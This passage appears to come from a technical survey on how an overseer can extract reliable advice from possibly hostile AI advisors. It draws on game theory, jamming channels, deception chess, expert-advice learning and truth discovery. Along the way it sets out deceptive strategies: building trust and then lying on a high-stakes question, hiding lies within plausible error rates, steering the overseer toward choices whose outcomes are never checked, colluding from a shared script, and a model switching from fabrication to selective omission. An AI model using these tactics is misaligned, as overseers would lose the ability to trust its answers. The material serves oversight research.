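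An error in the decoder nearly reversed the hint results. The original version took the first number in each message and fitted a single line from those numbers to ω. That worked for messages such as "0.50". With the hint, however, one model might send "Interval 7", which the decoder read as 7.0, and then "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven-interval partition to six decimals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder scored it as an advisor with two intervals and an information share of 0.17. After the team fitted a separate rule for each message format, the same messages scored six intervals and 0.54. No check in the original analysis would have caught the mistake. The team found it by scoring the raw text directly, without fitting anything. An overseer can also misread an informative advisor's answers in this way and wrongly dismiss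 it.

A stated conflict of interest did not make the models' advice useless, which is encouraging for users of models like these. But honesty was also the advisor's best policy in this experiment. When the decoder learns how messages relate to the truth, an advisor that reveals everything has a loss of b², and any vagueness adds to that. Following the hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the advisor. The models also never learned how the decoder had interpreted their earlier messages, so they could not respond to being corrected.

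Other work suggests that models can adapt when the rules change. *Verification Required* (2026) had one language model try to persuade another and varied how far the receiver could rely on what it was told. A disclosure rule largely stopped the sender, a Grok 4.1 model, from fabricating claims, but the model then switched to mentioning only the favourable attributes. Unlike a constant offset, which a reader can subtract, an omitted drawback can't be recovered from the message.

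Training could also teach an advisor to exploit the overseer. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trains a sender with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for persuading a receiver whose parameters stay frozen. The sender can then learn to exploit any weakness in how that receiver interprets messages.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that an advisor learning by reinforcement never settles on a stable language when its preferences differ from the receiver's. But the same paper cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides were learning and the messages conveyed a substantial amount of information. An overseer in that position may still get useful advice, but would have to keep relearning what the messages mean.

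### Secrets that last

The hidden coin gives the advisor a new secret every round, but many real secrets stay the same from round to round. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied games with lasting secrets between 1965 and 1968, as part of research on arms control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects the papers. Their central result is that a player who keeps using private information reveals it.

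An example from Renault (2008), a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, can be restated as an advice problem. One of two suppliers pays the advisor for orders, and only the advisor knows which. Each month the advisor recommends a supplier and, at the same time, the overseer bars one of the two from that month's orders. The advisor gains 1 if it recommends the paying supplier and the overseer bars the other, and 0 otherwise. The overseer loses whatever the advisor gains, and it sees the recommendations but never the payments.

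If they played for a single month, the advisor should recommend the paying supplier, which would earn it ½ on average. Over many months that policy earns almost nothing on average, because the first recommendation reveals which supplier is paying and the overseer can bar that supplier from then on. The advisor does best in the long run by ignoring what it knows and tossing a coin each month. It then picks the paying supplier half the time, and that supplier is unbarred in half of those months, for an average of ¼.

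An informed player sometimes does best by revealing only part of what it knows. Renault describes a game with two equally likely states, a and b, in which the informed player earns nothing in the long run by either revealing or hiding the state. It can earn 1 per round by picking one of two actions at random at the start, with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the one that suits the true state, and repeating it for ever. The other player's belief in one of the states then rises from 50% to 75% and stays there.

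The general theorem covers every zero-sum game of this form with a finite number of states and actions. Suppose the other player assigns probabilities p to the possible states, and let u(p) be what the informed player could secure per round if it ignored its secret. In the long run, the most the informed player can secure per round is the value at p of the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. To secure this, it discloses all, some or none of its secret once, at the start, and then plays as if it knew no more than its opponent.

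The advisor cannot keep disclosing information indefinitely, because there is only so much to learn about one fixed fact. Renault's bound implies that with two equally likely states, 10,000 rounds and an overseer that knows the advisor's strategy, the overseer's probability for either state shifts by at most half a percentage point per round on average. After a while the advisor's behaviour hardly depends on its secret. The overseer can hold the advisor to the theorem's limit even without knowing the advisor's strategy, by playing the best strategy for a long finite game and restarting each time that game ends.

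This protection depends on how the payoff is calculated over the rounds. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended the theorem from long-run averages to other payoffs that no finite number of early rounds can affect. The informed player can still secure the same amount, but in some of these games its opponent can no longer prevent it from getting more.

An advisor that answers unrelated factual questions has a new secret each time, so the theorem doesn't protect the overseer on any single question. But the advisor's loyalties are the same secret from one question to the next. A hostile advisor can gain from its hostility only by answering differently from a loyal one, and those differences are evidence of its loyalties, so it has to imitate a loyal advisor closely to keep them secret.

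### When imitation destroys communication

Information theorists have worked out exactly when an imitator can stop all communication. Their model, the *arbitrarily varying channel*, has a sender, a receiver and a jammer who controls the state of the channel. Sarwate (2025), in *Communication against restricted adversaries*, calls them Alice, Bob and James. Here, Alice is an honest advisor, Bob is the overseer and James is a dishonest advisor.

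Suppose the line adds James's digit to Alice's. Alice sends 0110, James sends 1010, and Bob receives 1120. He would have received the same string if Alice had sent 1010 and James 0110. If both strings are valid messages, Bob can't tell which one came from Alice. Longer messages don't help, because James can always send a longer one too.

A channel with this weakness is *symmetrizable*. Let W(y | x, s) be the chance that Bob receives y when Alice sends x and James puts the line in state s. James needs a strategy U(s | x′), which tells him how to choose s when he is pretending that the message is x′, such that for all x, x′ and y

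Σₛ W(y | x, s) U(s | x′) = Σₛ W(y | x′, s) U(s | x)

The left side describes what Bob sees when x is real and x′ is fake, and the right side describes the reverse. *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited* proves that if Alice and Bob share no secret, the rate at which they can communicate reliably is zero if and only if the channel is symmetrizable. *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (2025) expresses this condition as a number that is zero when the imitation is perfect. The number is the largest gap between the two sides over all pairs of messages, after James has chosen U to make that gap as small as possible.

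A jammer needs less power to block a message when he can see more of it. *Symmetrizability for Myopic AVCs*, by Budkuley, Dey and colleagues, considers a jammer who can flip a limited share of a message's bits. If he cannot see the message, he must be able to flip half of them to stop communication. If he sees it perfectly, slightly more than a quarter is enough. If a quarter of the bits in his view of the message are wrong, being able to flip a third is enough, though a smaller share might also be enough.

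Sarwate gives similar figures for a jammer who erases symbols. If he can erase 30% of them without seeing any, Alice and Bob can still communicate at 70% of the full rate, but if he sees the whole message they get at most 40%. A jammer who learns each symbol one step late does no more harm than one who sees nothing, as long as Alice randomises her encoding, so almost all of his advantage comes from knowing the current symbol. A dishonest advisor that knows the answer to the current question has the same advantage, so the worst-case figures are the closer comparison.

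A secret key shared by Alice and Bob makes the problem easier, because James can't imitate messages that depend on the key. An overseer who is unsure whether its only advisor is honest can't share such a key, because a dishonest advisor would receive it too. Sarwate also discusses *list decoding*, in which Bob settles for a short list of candidates. In the example with added digits, he could say that Alice sent either 0110 or 1010 if he knew that these were the only two messages involved. An overseer with one honest and one dishonest advisor can likewise sometimes narrow the question to two answers but not choose between them.

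Imitation may also require resources from James. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019), which describes the fake message as an "impostor", calculates the minimum he needs to make the channel symmetric. If he has less than that, he cannot do it.

### Advice at the chessboard

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using chess to study advisors that may be hostile. A player would receive advice from an oracle, an AI that can only exchange messages. The oracle would be far better at chess than the player, and a random draw would decide whether its goal is for the player to win or lose. The player would know the odds of the draw but not its result.

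The proposal would use self-play, the method behind DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, to train four AIs: the player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent that knows nothing about oracles. The player would choose a move before hearing any advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, so researchers could see whether the advice had any effect. They would mainly measure how likely the oracle has to be friendly before the player listens at all. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%.

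An oracle can be worth following even if it is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of N doors and an oracle that knows which door. A player who cannot evaluate the oracle's advice should follow it whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors and a 30% chance that the oracle is friendly, following it finds the prize at least 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

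Below that threshold, the game resembles the hidden coin. Suppose the oracle has only a 5% chance of being friendly and always names an empty door when hostile. The player could then do slightly better than chance by avoiding the named door. A hostile oracle can prevent this by naming the winning door about 5% of the time. The named door then has a 10% chance of hiding the prize, like every other door, so the advice is worthless.

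A hostile oracle has a harder task in chess than with the doors, because the player can see the consequences of its advice. It must avoid obviously bad moves, or the player will stop listening. It could recommend strong moves to win trust, but a few of those might put the player in a position that is easy to win without help. A friendly oracle can also have trouble winning trust because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a hostile oracle can say anything that a friendly one can. This is also how the jammer attacks. The best moves may look strange to a human, so a friendly oracle may have to recommend moves that look good as well as being good.

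Members of the forum LessWrong later played two games of "deception chess" against a chess program, with people in all the other roles. Each player had three advisors who were better at chess, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The advisors argued in a shared chat.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game. The player's strength was roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the strongest advisors were around 1500 to 1600. The organiser, who was also the honest advisor, estimated the opposing chess program at 1200 to 1300. The player won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the two deceivers was the honest advisor. That deceiver had planned to build trust and betray the player later, but the program's position collapsed first. At move 21 he argued against a queen move that he privately thought was best, making up a worry that the queen would be trapped.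 Computer analysis showed that the worry was correct and that his lie had saved the player from a possibly losing blunder. The honest advisor had recommended the queen move, and later aroused suspicion by recommending a pawn advance that he thought was winning.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisors were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost. His decisive mistake was a capture that one of the deceivers recommended and the honest advisor called a terrible blunder. With the clock running down, he captured at once, though he said afterwards that he had been sure this deceiver was lying. He had also wrongly thought there was only one liar, and had struggled with chess notation.

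The first player won even though he misjudged who was honest. The second player spotted a liar but still lost. The first player says he won because he concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisors. This worked because the skill gap was small enough for him to recognise a good move when someone suggested it. The gap was larger in the second game, so the advisors could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead and fell back on general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest advisor. Two games with different players, opponents and advisors can't establish that the skill gap caused the different results.

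### Conditions for invertibility

An overseer can recover the truth from an advisor's answers only if those answers depend on the truth. If the advisor has its own aims, the overseer's rule for interpreting the answers will keep working only if the advisor settles its policy before the overseer settles the rule. In the hidden-coin game, an overseer who reverses the answers of an advisor stuck at q = 0.1 wins 90% of the time, but one who commits to reversing before the advisor chooses q can lose every time. The benchmark's decoder learned its rule from messages the models had already sent, so the order was favourable. Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that order, because the model may change its answers if the prompt reveals how the overseer will use them. Retraining the model on the overseer's decisions puts the overseer's rule first, as in the persuasion training with a frozen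 receiver.

The advisor's interests also must not be fully opposed to the overseer's. An enemy that expects the overseer to study its answers can choose q = ½ from the start, so that the overseer learns nothing from them. With partly shared interests, the result depends on whether the advisor can commit to a policy. If the overseer will learn to read whatever policy the advisor adopts, the biased advisor in the Crawford-Sobel game does best by revealing everything. If the advisor can still change its message after seeing the truth, and the overseer knows this, no rule recovers more than the interval the truth lies in, and from b = ¼ upwards the messages carry no information. The need for partly shared interests is weaker when secrets last. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, in games like the one with the two suppliers, even an enemy must either reveal its secret or stop profiting from it.

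Finally, the advisor must not be able to gain by imitating an honest one. If imitation doesn't set back a hostile advisor's goals, the advisor can make its messages indistinguishable from honest ones, and symmetrizability then rules out every decoding method. In chess, imitation does set back a hostile oracle's goals, because the moves that make it look friendly also help the player win. This protects the overseer only if the help outweighs the damage the advisor can do later, so it offers little protection when a single late decision matters more than all the earlier ones combined. Evidence that the overseer can check makes imitation harder, because an honest advisor can produce it and an imitator may have to forge it.

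## Learning whom to follow as outcomes arrive

An overseer who asks an AI model to forecast next month's sales will know next month whether the model was right. When the truth comes out after every decision, the overseer can start without knowing which advisors are good and still make nearly as few errors as the best of them. The overseer doesn't need a set of labelled questions or have to assume that the advisors' errors follow a stable pattern. Computer scientists call the problem of learning whom to follow in this setting *prediction with expert advice*.

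### Exponential weights

The obvious approach for an overseer is to follow whichever advisor has made the fewest errors so far. This works well if each advisor's accuracy is steady, because the lead then changes only a few times. But *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which it fails badly. Two advisors start half an error apart and then take turns being wrong, so the one in the lead is always the next to be wrong. Over 10,000 questions, each advisor makes about 5,000 errors, and the overseer makes nearly 10,000.

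The standard remedy is an algorithm called exponential weights, or Hedge, which *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) traces back to a 1989 paper by Littlestone and Warmuth. For N advisors and a series of yes/no questions, it works like this:

1. Give every advisor a weight of 1.
2. For each question, pick one advisor at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follow its answer.
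3. When the truth comes out, multiply the weight of every advisor that was wrong by e^(−η), including those the overseer did not follow. Then go on to the next question.

The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how quickly errors count against an advisor. The measure of success is *regret*, the overseer's expected number of errors minus the number made by the best single advisor in hindsight.

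The proof that regret stays small tracks the total weight, which starts at N. If the best advisor makes L errors, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL), so the total can't end any lower than that. On a question where the overseer has a chance h of being wrong, the total gets multiplied by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8). Over T questions with H expected errors, this means that e^(−ηL) ≤ N e^(−ηH + η²T/8), and taking logarithms gives

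H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With a low learning rate the first term is large, because the overseer takes a long time to abandon bad advisors. With a high one the second term is large, because the overseer overreacts to single errors. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

An overseer who doesn't know the number of questions T in advance can lower the learning rate η over time. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a regret bound of √(T ln N) for this version, about 41% higher than the bound for a fixed η chosen with T known.

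The proof holds however the advisors choose their answers. They can conspire and know the algorithm and all the current weights, as long as they answer before the overseer makes its random pick. No other method can do much better in the worst case. If a fair coin toss decides each correct answer, the overseer will make about 5,000 errors in 10,000 questions whatever method it uses, but the luckiest of twenty guessing advisors will make about 93 fewer.

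### Entering each advisor twice

Doing nearly as well as the best advisor is not much use if all of them are usually wrong. The overseer can fix this by entering each advisor twice, once as given and once with its answers reversed. If an advisor is usually wrong, its reversed copy gains weight by being right, so the overseer needs no separate test for anti-correlated advisors.

Ten advisors and their reversals make twenty entries. Over 10,000 questions, the bound is √(10,000 × ln 20 / 2), or about 122 extra errors. If one advisor is right 30% of the time, its reversed copy is right 70% of the time and makes about 3,000 errors. The overseer can therefore expect at most about 3,122 errors, or at least about 69% accuracy, even if the other nine advisors are useless. The bound for the ten advisors alone would be 107, so adding the reversals raises it by only 15.

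The learning rate in this example is 0.049, so each error cuts an entry's weight by about 5%. If the other nine advisors guess and every entry errs at exactly its average rate, the good reversed copy has 5% of the total weight at the start, 51% after 300 questions and 88% after 500. The overseer then makes roughly 60 extra errors in all, half the bound.

Exponential weights also protects an overseer against a hostile advisor that starts telling the truth once the overseer commits to reversing its answers. The overseer treats the advisor and a reversed copy of it as two advisors. Over T yes-or-no questions, the two make exactly T errors in total, so one of them makes at most T/2. With a single hostile advisor and 10,000 questions, the overseer can expect at most 5,059 errors, however often the advisor switches between lying and telling the truth. The overseer can also include its own unaided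 judgment as another advisor, which ensures that it does not do much worse than it would have alone.

Since the bound depends only on the logarithm of N, extra entries raise it only slightly. An advisor that is reliable on chemistry and reliably wrong on law needs four entries, one for each way of following or reversing it on the two topics. Ten advisors then need 40 entries, which gives a bound of 136. On four-option questions, the options can be permuted in 24 ways, one of which corrects an advisor that always names the option after the right one. Entering all 24 for each of ten advisors gives a bound of 166.

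### One question worth 5,000 others

These guarantees weight every error equally. Suppose ten advisors answer 10,000 ordinary questions and then one that matters as much as 5,000 ordinary ones. Nine are honest, and each answers 90% of the ordinary questions correctly and gets the last one right. The tenth is right on every ordinary question and lies on the last.

With a learning rate of 0.049 and reversed copies included, the overseer makes about 60 errors on the ordinary questions. By the end it relies almost entirely on the tenth advisor, so it follows the lie and finishes with a loss of about 5,060. Following any of the honest advisors would have led to a loss of about 1,000.

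The theorem still holds, but it assumed that no single loss is greater than 1. If question t is worth sₜ, the best bound becomes

regret ≤ √(ln N × Σ sₜ² / 2)

The large question adds 25 million to the sum, and all the others together add 10,000. The bound is about 6,120, which is more than the large question is worth, so it offers no protection on that question. The algorithms that de Rooij and colleagues propose don't need to know the range of losses in advance, but their guarantees still weaken as the range grows.

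An overseer that knew the large question was coming could protect itself somewhat by learning more slowly. The learning rate that minimises the new bound is about 0.001. At that rate, the honest advisors keep enough weight that the overseer follows the liar on the last question only 23% of the time, and its expected loss on that question is about 1,140. But it also makes about 1,550 errors on the ordinary questions, because it is slow to drop the entries that are usually wrong. Its total loss of about 2,690 is still far above 1,000, and would be higher if more of the advisors were liars.

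### Enemies that wait

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains why an enemy might behave like the tenth advisor. In Sobel's models, one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can show it is reliable only through its actions, such as consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth until the stakes are high enough, and then use the trust it has earned to deceive.

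A simplified version with two questions, worth x₁ and x₂, shows when waiting is worthwhile. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. On a question worth x, the overseer chooses a probability a that the answer is yes and loses x(a − ω)², where ω is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A friendly advisor always tells the truth. An enemy gains whatever the overseer loses. The overseer starts with a probability λ, greater than ½, that the advisor is a friend, and learns the correct answer after each question.

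On the second question the enemy has no further use for its reputation, so it lies. If it told the truth the first time, as a friend would have, the overseer still trusts it with probability λ and loses x₂λ². If it lied the first time, the overseer knows that it is an enemy, ignores it and loses only x₂/4. Lying on the first question, when the overseer expects the truth, gains the enemy x₁. So the enemy does best to wait if

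x₂(λ² − ¼) ≥ x₁

At λ = 0.9, the enemy tells the truth on the first question if the second is worth at least 1.8 times as much. At λ = 0.6, the second has to be worth about nine times as much. The more an overseer trusts an advisor at the start, the less the stakes have to rise for an enemy to wait before lying.

Under exponential weights, each of the tenth advisor's 10,000 right answers strengthens the case for following it on the last question. But if a friend and an enemy would both have answered those questions truthfully, the answers are evidence of competence, not loyalty, and λ should keep its initial value.

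Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which destroys the trust. In their own model, the adversary is openly hostile and gains by seeming ignorant. A spy leaves secret information unused for a while, so the target starts to act more openly.

One lie exposes the enemy in the two-question game because a friend is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors whose private information is noisy, such as insiders and gurus in asset markets. The noise lets an opportunist manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because any false statement might have been an honest mistake.

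For example, suppose a friend is right 80% of the time. An enemy has the same information but lies on one question in ten, chosen at random, so it is right 74% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is an enemy by only 1.3. If the advisor is an enemy, the overseer will typically need nearly 300 questions to raise those odds by a factor of 20. The enemy could do much more damage with the same number of lies by saving them for high-stakes questions, so the overseer should check whether an advisor's errors cluster there.

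Keeping a record of an advisor's answers can also make an honest advisor less truthful. Sobel assumed that a good advisor tells the truth, as did Benabou and Laroque, but Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness*. One of Morris's examples is a financial advisor who may secretly want to offload an asset. A bad advisor recommends the asset more often than a good one, so recommending it lowers an advisor's reputation even if the recommendation turns out to be right. Good advisors who want the investor to keep listening therefore have a reason to warn against the asset even when they believe it is a good buy. If later decisions matter enough to the good advisor, the present advice conveys no information.

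Morris finds that an investor might sometimes do better by committing to ignore the advisor's record. But the record also restrains bad advisors and helps the investor identify them, so whether ignoring it is better overall depends on the details.

### Dishonest reports of outcomes

The overseer often learns the outcomes from other people, who may lie about them. For example, a marketplace that recommends merchants based on customer reviews can promote a merchant who pays for good ones. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, studied a system that makes decisions for many users, one at a time, after which each user reports how bad the decision was for them. An unknown set of users reports honestly, while the rest can coordinate and report whatever they like.

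Christiano's algorithms guarantee that the honest users together lose little more than if they had known who was honest, pooled their data and learned from it in the usual way. In the simplest setting, the additional regret per user is on the order of √(kα), where k is the number of decisions per user and α is the fraction of users who are manipulative. If α is 0.2, that is about 0.45 for one decision and 4.5 for a hundred, up to a constant factor, so the additional regret per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. The guarantee holds even if most users are manipulative. It also applies to every possible set of users at once, so the "honest" users can be any group with similar tastes.

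To achieve this, the system runs a separate learning algorithm for each advisor that decides how much the advisor takes part in each user's decisions. If a dishonest user keeps giving a good advisor bad reports, the algorithm learns to withdraw the advisor from that user's decisions, and the reports stop hurting its standing with everyone else. If the system also knows who is connected to whom, it can replace α with the share of honest users' contacts who are manipulative. That share is usually much smaller, so the guarantee can be useful from the first decision.

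Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers users who deal directly with each other. In one example, Alice can give up 1 unit of payoff to do Bob a favour that is worth slightly more than 1 unit to him on average but sometimes brings him no benefit. If Bob reports no benefit, other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice never did the favour or Bob is lying. With N users, T interactions and payoffs of at most ρ, honest users who follow Christiano's protocol earn at most on the order of ρ(NT²)^(1/3) less than they would have earned by dealing only with each other. No protocol can guarantee a shortfall below the order of ρ√(NT), because honest users must take some losses to find out who is dishonest.

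The protocol needs verifiable identities, and enough malicious users can still do a lot of damage. Christiano suggests that entry fees might offset this damage. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to ρ, so it offers little protection against a merchant who delivers a thousand small orders and then disappears with the payment for a very large one.

### Outcomes that are altered, late or missing

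Regret compares the overseer's performance with each advisor's on the outcomes that actually occurred, which can be misleading if the advice influenced those outcomes. Suppose an advisor warns that a supplier will go bankrupt. The overseer's company cancels its orders, and the supplier goes bankrupt as a result. The overseer then gives the advisor more weight because its forecast was correct. An overseer can have almost no regret by this measure and still be much worse off than if it had ignored the advisor from the start.

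Late outcomes slow learning. If the truth about each question comes out only after 99 more questions, the overseer can run 100 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last question before its next one. With twenty entries and 10,000 questions, each copy handles 100 questions, and the bounds add up to about 1,224 extra errors, ten times the bound without delay. A hostile advisor can also lie on 100 questions in a row before the overseer learns of the first lie.

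Sometimes the overseer sees the outcome of only the option it chose. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have. The usual method for these *bandit* problems divides each observed loss by the overseer's probability of choosing that option, and counts unobserved losses as zero. This estimate is right on average, but very noisy for options the overseer rarely chooses.

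Christiano proves that dishonest users make this problem much worse when there are many options. With S options, any algorithm can leave a large group of honest users with substantial losses over the first S/2 decisions each of them makes, even though a single option would have given them all no loss. Pooling their data is then little better than learning alone.

A strategic advisor can steer the overseer towards choices that leave its advice untested. If it tells the bank to reject a good applicant and the bank agrees, nobody finds out that the advice was wrong. The weights don't change on questions whose answers never come out, so an advisor can be wrong on them every time without losing influence.

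## Comparing several advisors without an answer key

An overseer that never learns the correct answers can't weight its advisors by their track records. But it can put the same questions to several of them and count how often each pair agrees. If the advisors err independently, the overseer can use those counts to work out how reliable each one is, even one that is usually wrong, but not whether the group as a whole leans towards the truth or away from it. Computer scientists use the term *truth discovery* for inferring the right answers and each source's reliability together, without labels.

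### Reliability from agreement alone

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard model in 1979. It assumes that each advisor has its own error rates and that, for a given correct answer, one advisor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The simplest version, the "one-coin" model, gives each advisor a single probability p of being right, whichever answer is correct.

Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and assume that yes is correct half the time. An advisor's correlation with the truth is then θ = 2p − 1, which in this case equals Youden's index. The overseer can't observe θ, but it can observe how often two advisors agree minus how often they disagree. Call this C. If advisors i and j err independently,

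C(i, j) = θᵢ × θⱼ

Take three advisors. A is right 80% of the time (θ = 0.6), B 70% (θ = 0.4) and C only 25% (θ = −0.5). The overseer knows none of this and sees only the following:

| Pair | Share of questions on which they agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 0.24 |
| A and C | 35% | −0.30 |
| B and C | 40% | −0.20 |

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, isolate one advisor by multiplying the two products that involve it and dividing by the one that does not:

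θ_A² = C(A, B) × C(A, C) / C(B, C) = 0.24 × (−0.30) / (−0.20) = 0.36

The other two advisors' correlations cancel, so θ_A is 0.6 or −0.6. The same step gives 0.4 or −0.4 for B and 0.5 or −0.5 for C. A and B agree more often than chance, so they have the same sign, and C has the opposite one. So A, B and C are right either 80%, 70% and 25% of the time, or 20%, 30% and 75% of the time.

No amount of further agreement data will separate the two, because flipping the sign of every θ leaves every product unchanged. A similar ambiguity arises when researchers look for a representation of truth inside a single model. With only two advisors, even the magnitudes of the θs would be unknown, since a product of 0.24 could come from 0.6 and 0.4 or from 0.8 and 0.3.

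These estimates are less precise than those from the same number of labeled questions. With 1,000 unlabeled questions, the estimate of A's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, which is what the overseer would get by checking A against about 190 labels. Weak advisors require far more questions. Under Bonald and Combes's bounds, halving all the correlations multiplies the number of questions needed for the same precision by about 16.

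The method also works for advisors that err more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no, or the reverse. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) shows that the covariance of two such advisors' answers is the product of their Youden's indices, times a factor that depends only on the proportion of questions whose true answer is yes. An overseer who doesn't know that proportion can still rank the advisors, though, as before, the whole ranking may be reversed.

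### Settling the sign

The overseer's accuracy depends heavily on choosing the right one of the two solutions. A simple majority vote of A, B and C is right 65.5% of the time, which is worse than following either A or B alone. Reversing C's answers before the vote raises this to 84.5%. If the overseer picks the mirror-image solution and reverses A and B instead, the vote is right 15.5% of the time.

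The usual solution is to assume that the advisors are right more often than wrong on average. That works here because the three correlations add up to 0.5. If two of the three advisors were reliably wrong, the same assumption could reverse the inferred answers.

It is safer to rely on one trusted advisor. The overseer only needs to know that this advisor beats chance, not how good it is. If A beats chance, then θ_A is 0.6, which determines the signs of θ_B and θ_C. The overseer can also serve as the trusted advisor itself. Suppose its own guesses are right 55% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the advisors'. It would need to answer about 840 questions before its agreement with the combined vote was two standard errors above zero.

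A few labels do the same job faster, because the overseer only has to tell whether the combined vote is 84.5% or 15.5% accurate and does not have to measure each advisor separately. If it checks the combined vote on five labelled questions and accepts the solution that gets most of them right, it will choose correctly 97% of the time.

### Errors in common

All of this fails if something other than the truth influences all the advisors' answers. Suppose three advisors know nothing about a subject, and each independently repeats the same textbook's answer 80% of the time and contradicts it otherwise. If the textbook is right half the time, so is each advisor, and every θ is zero. Yet each pair agrees on 68% of the questions, so the formula returns 0.6 for all three, which is each advisor's correlation with the textbook rather than with the truth.

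Parisi and colleagues studied a deliberate version of this, a cartel whose members answer from a shared script. Their method gives each advisor a weight taken from the main pattern in the covariances. In simulations with 100 advisors, a third of them in a cartel, the advisor with the highest weight was the most accurate one at least 80% of the time. The method fails when the cartel is too large, and the limit can be quite low. If the script is unrelated to the truth, their theorem compares the sum of honest advisors' squared correlations with the truth to the sum of cartel members' squared correlations with the script. An honest advisor that is right 70% of the time contributes 0.16, while a cartel member that copies the script exactly contributes 1. Fourteen such members therefore outweigh 86 such honest advisors, and the method's results follow the script. A majority vote of the same hundred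 would be right about 99% of the time.

Language models can make the same errors without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, with up to ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing better advisors tends to make them less independent.

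*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models' errors were even more similar in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

A formula from survey sampling turns such correlations into an effective number of independent advisors. For k advisors whose errors have an average correlation φ,

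effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people was treated as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

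Two models can make the same error without having a special link, since a question may have one wrong answer that models in general tend to give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair with a baseline that depends on how often the remaining models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

### Discounting related models

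If copies inflate their own influence, one remedy is to give each group of copies a single shared vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested this on 13 AI agents built from five base models. The six agents that ran on Llama 3.2 were the weakest, with 43% to 49% accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The four that ran on Qwen 2.5 were the strongest, at 76% to 83%. The other three each ran on a different base model and scored 61% to 63%.

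The usual way to fit the Dawid-Skene model is to start with a majority vote, score each source by its agreement with that vote, give high scorers more weight, and repeat. With these agents, repeating these steps made the results worse. The six Llama agents agreed with each other, so each round raised their scores and moved the consensus further towards them. The final answers matched the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, and the method ranked the weakest agents as the most reliable. It worked well on simulated agents that erred independently, which suggests that shared errors caused the failure.

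Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, multiplies each agent's evidence by a weight. The simplest weight is 1 divided by the number of agents on the same base model, so each Llama agent gets a sixth of a vote and each Qwen agent gets a quarter. The Llama agents' share of the vote falls from 6/13 to 1/5. The method then estimates reliabilities and repeats, as before.

| Method | 160 MMLU questions | 10,000 MMLU questions |
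|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| BP-TD without down-weighting | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| BP-TD, one vote per base model | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| Best single agent, chosen using labels for half the questions | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Nearly all the gain came from the weights. On the smaller set, a single weighted vote without reliability estimates scored 71.7%. The repeated rounds added a usable ranking of the agents. In a version that grouped agents by how often they gave the same answer, the estimated reliabilities had a rank correlation of 0.94 with true accuracy, compared with −0.62 for Dawid-Skene.

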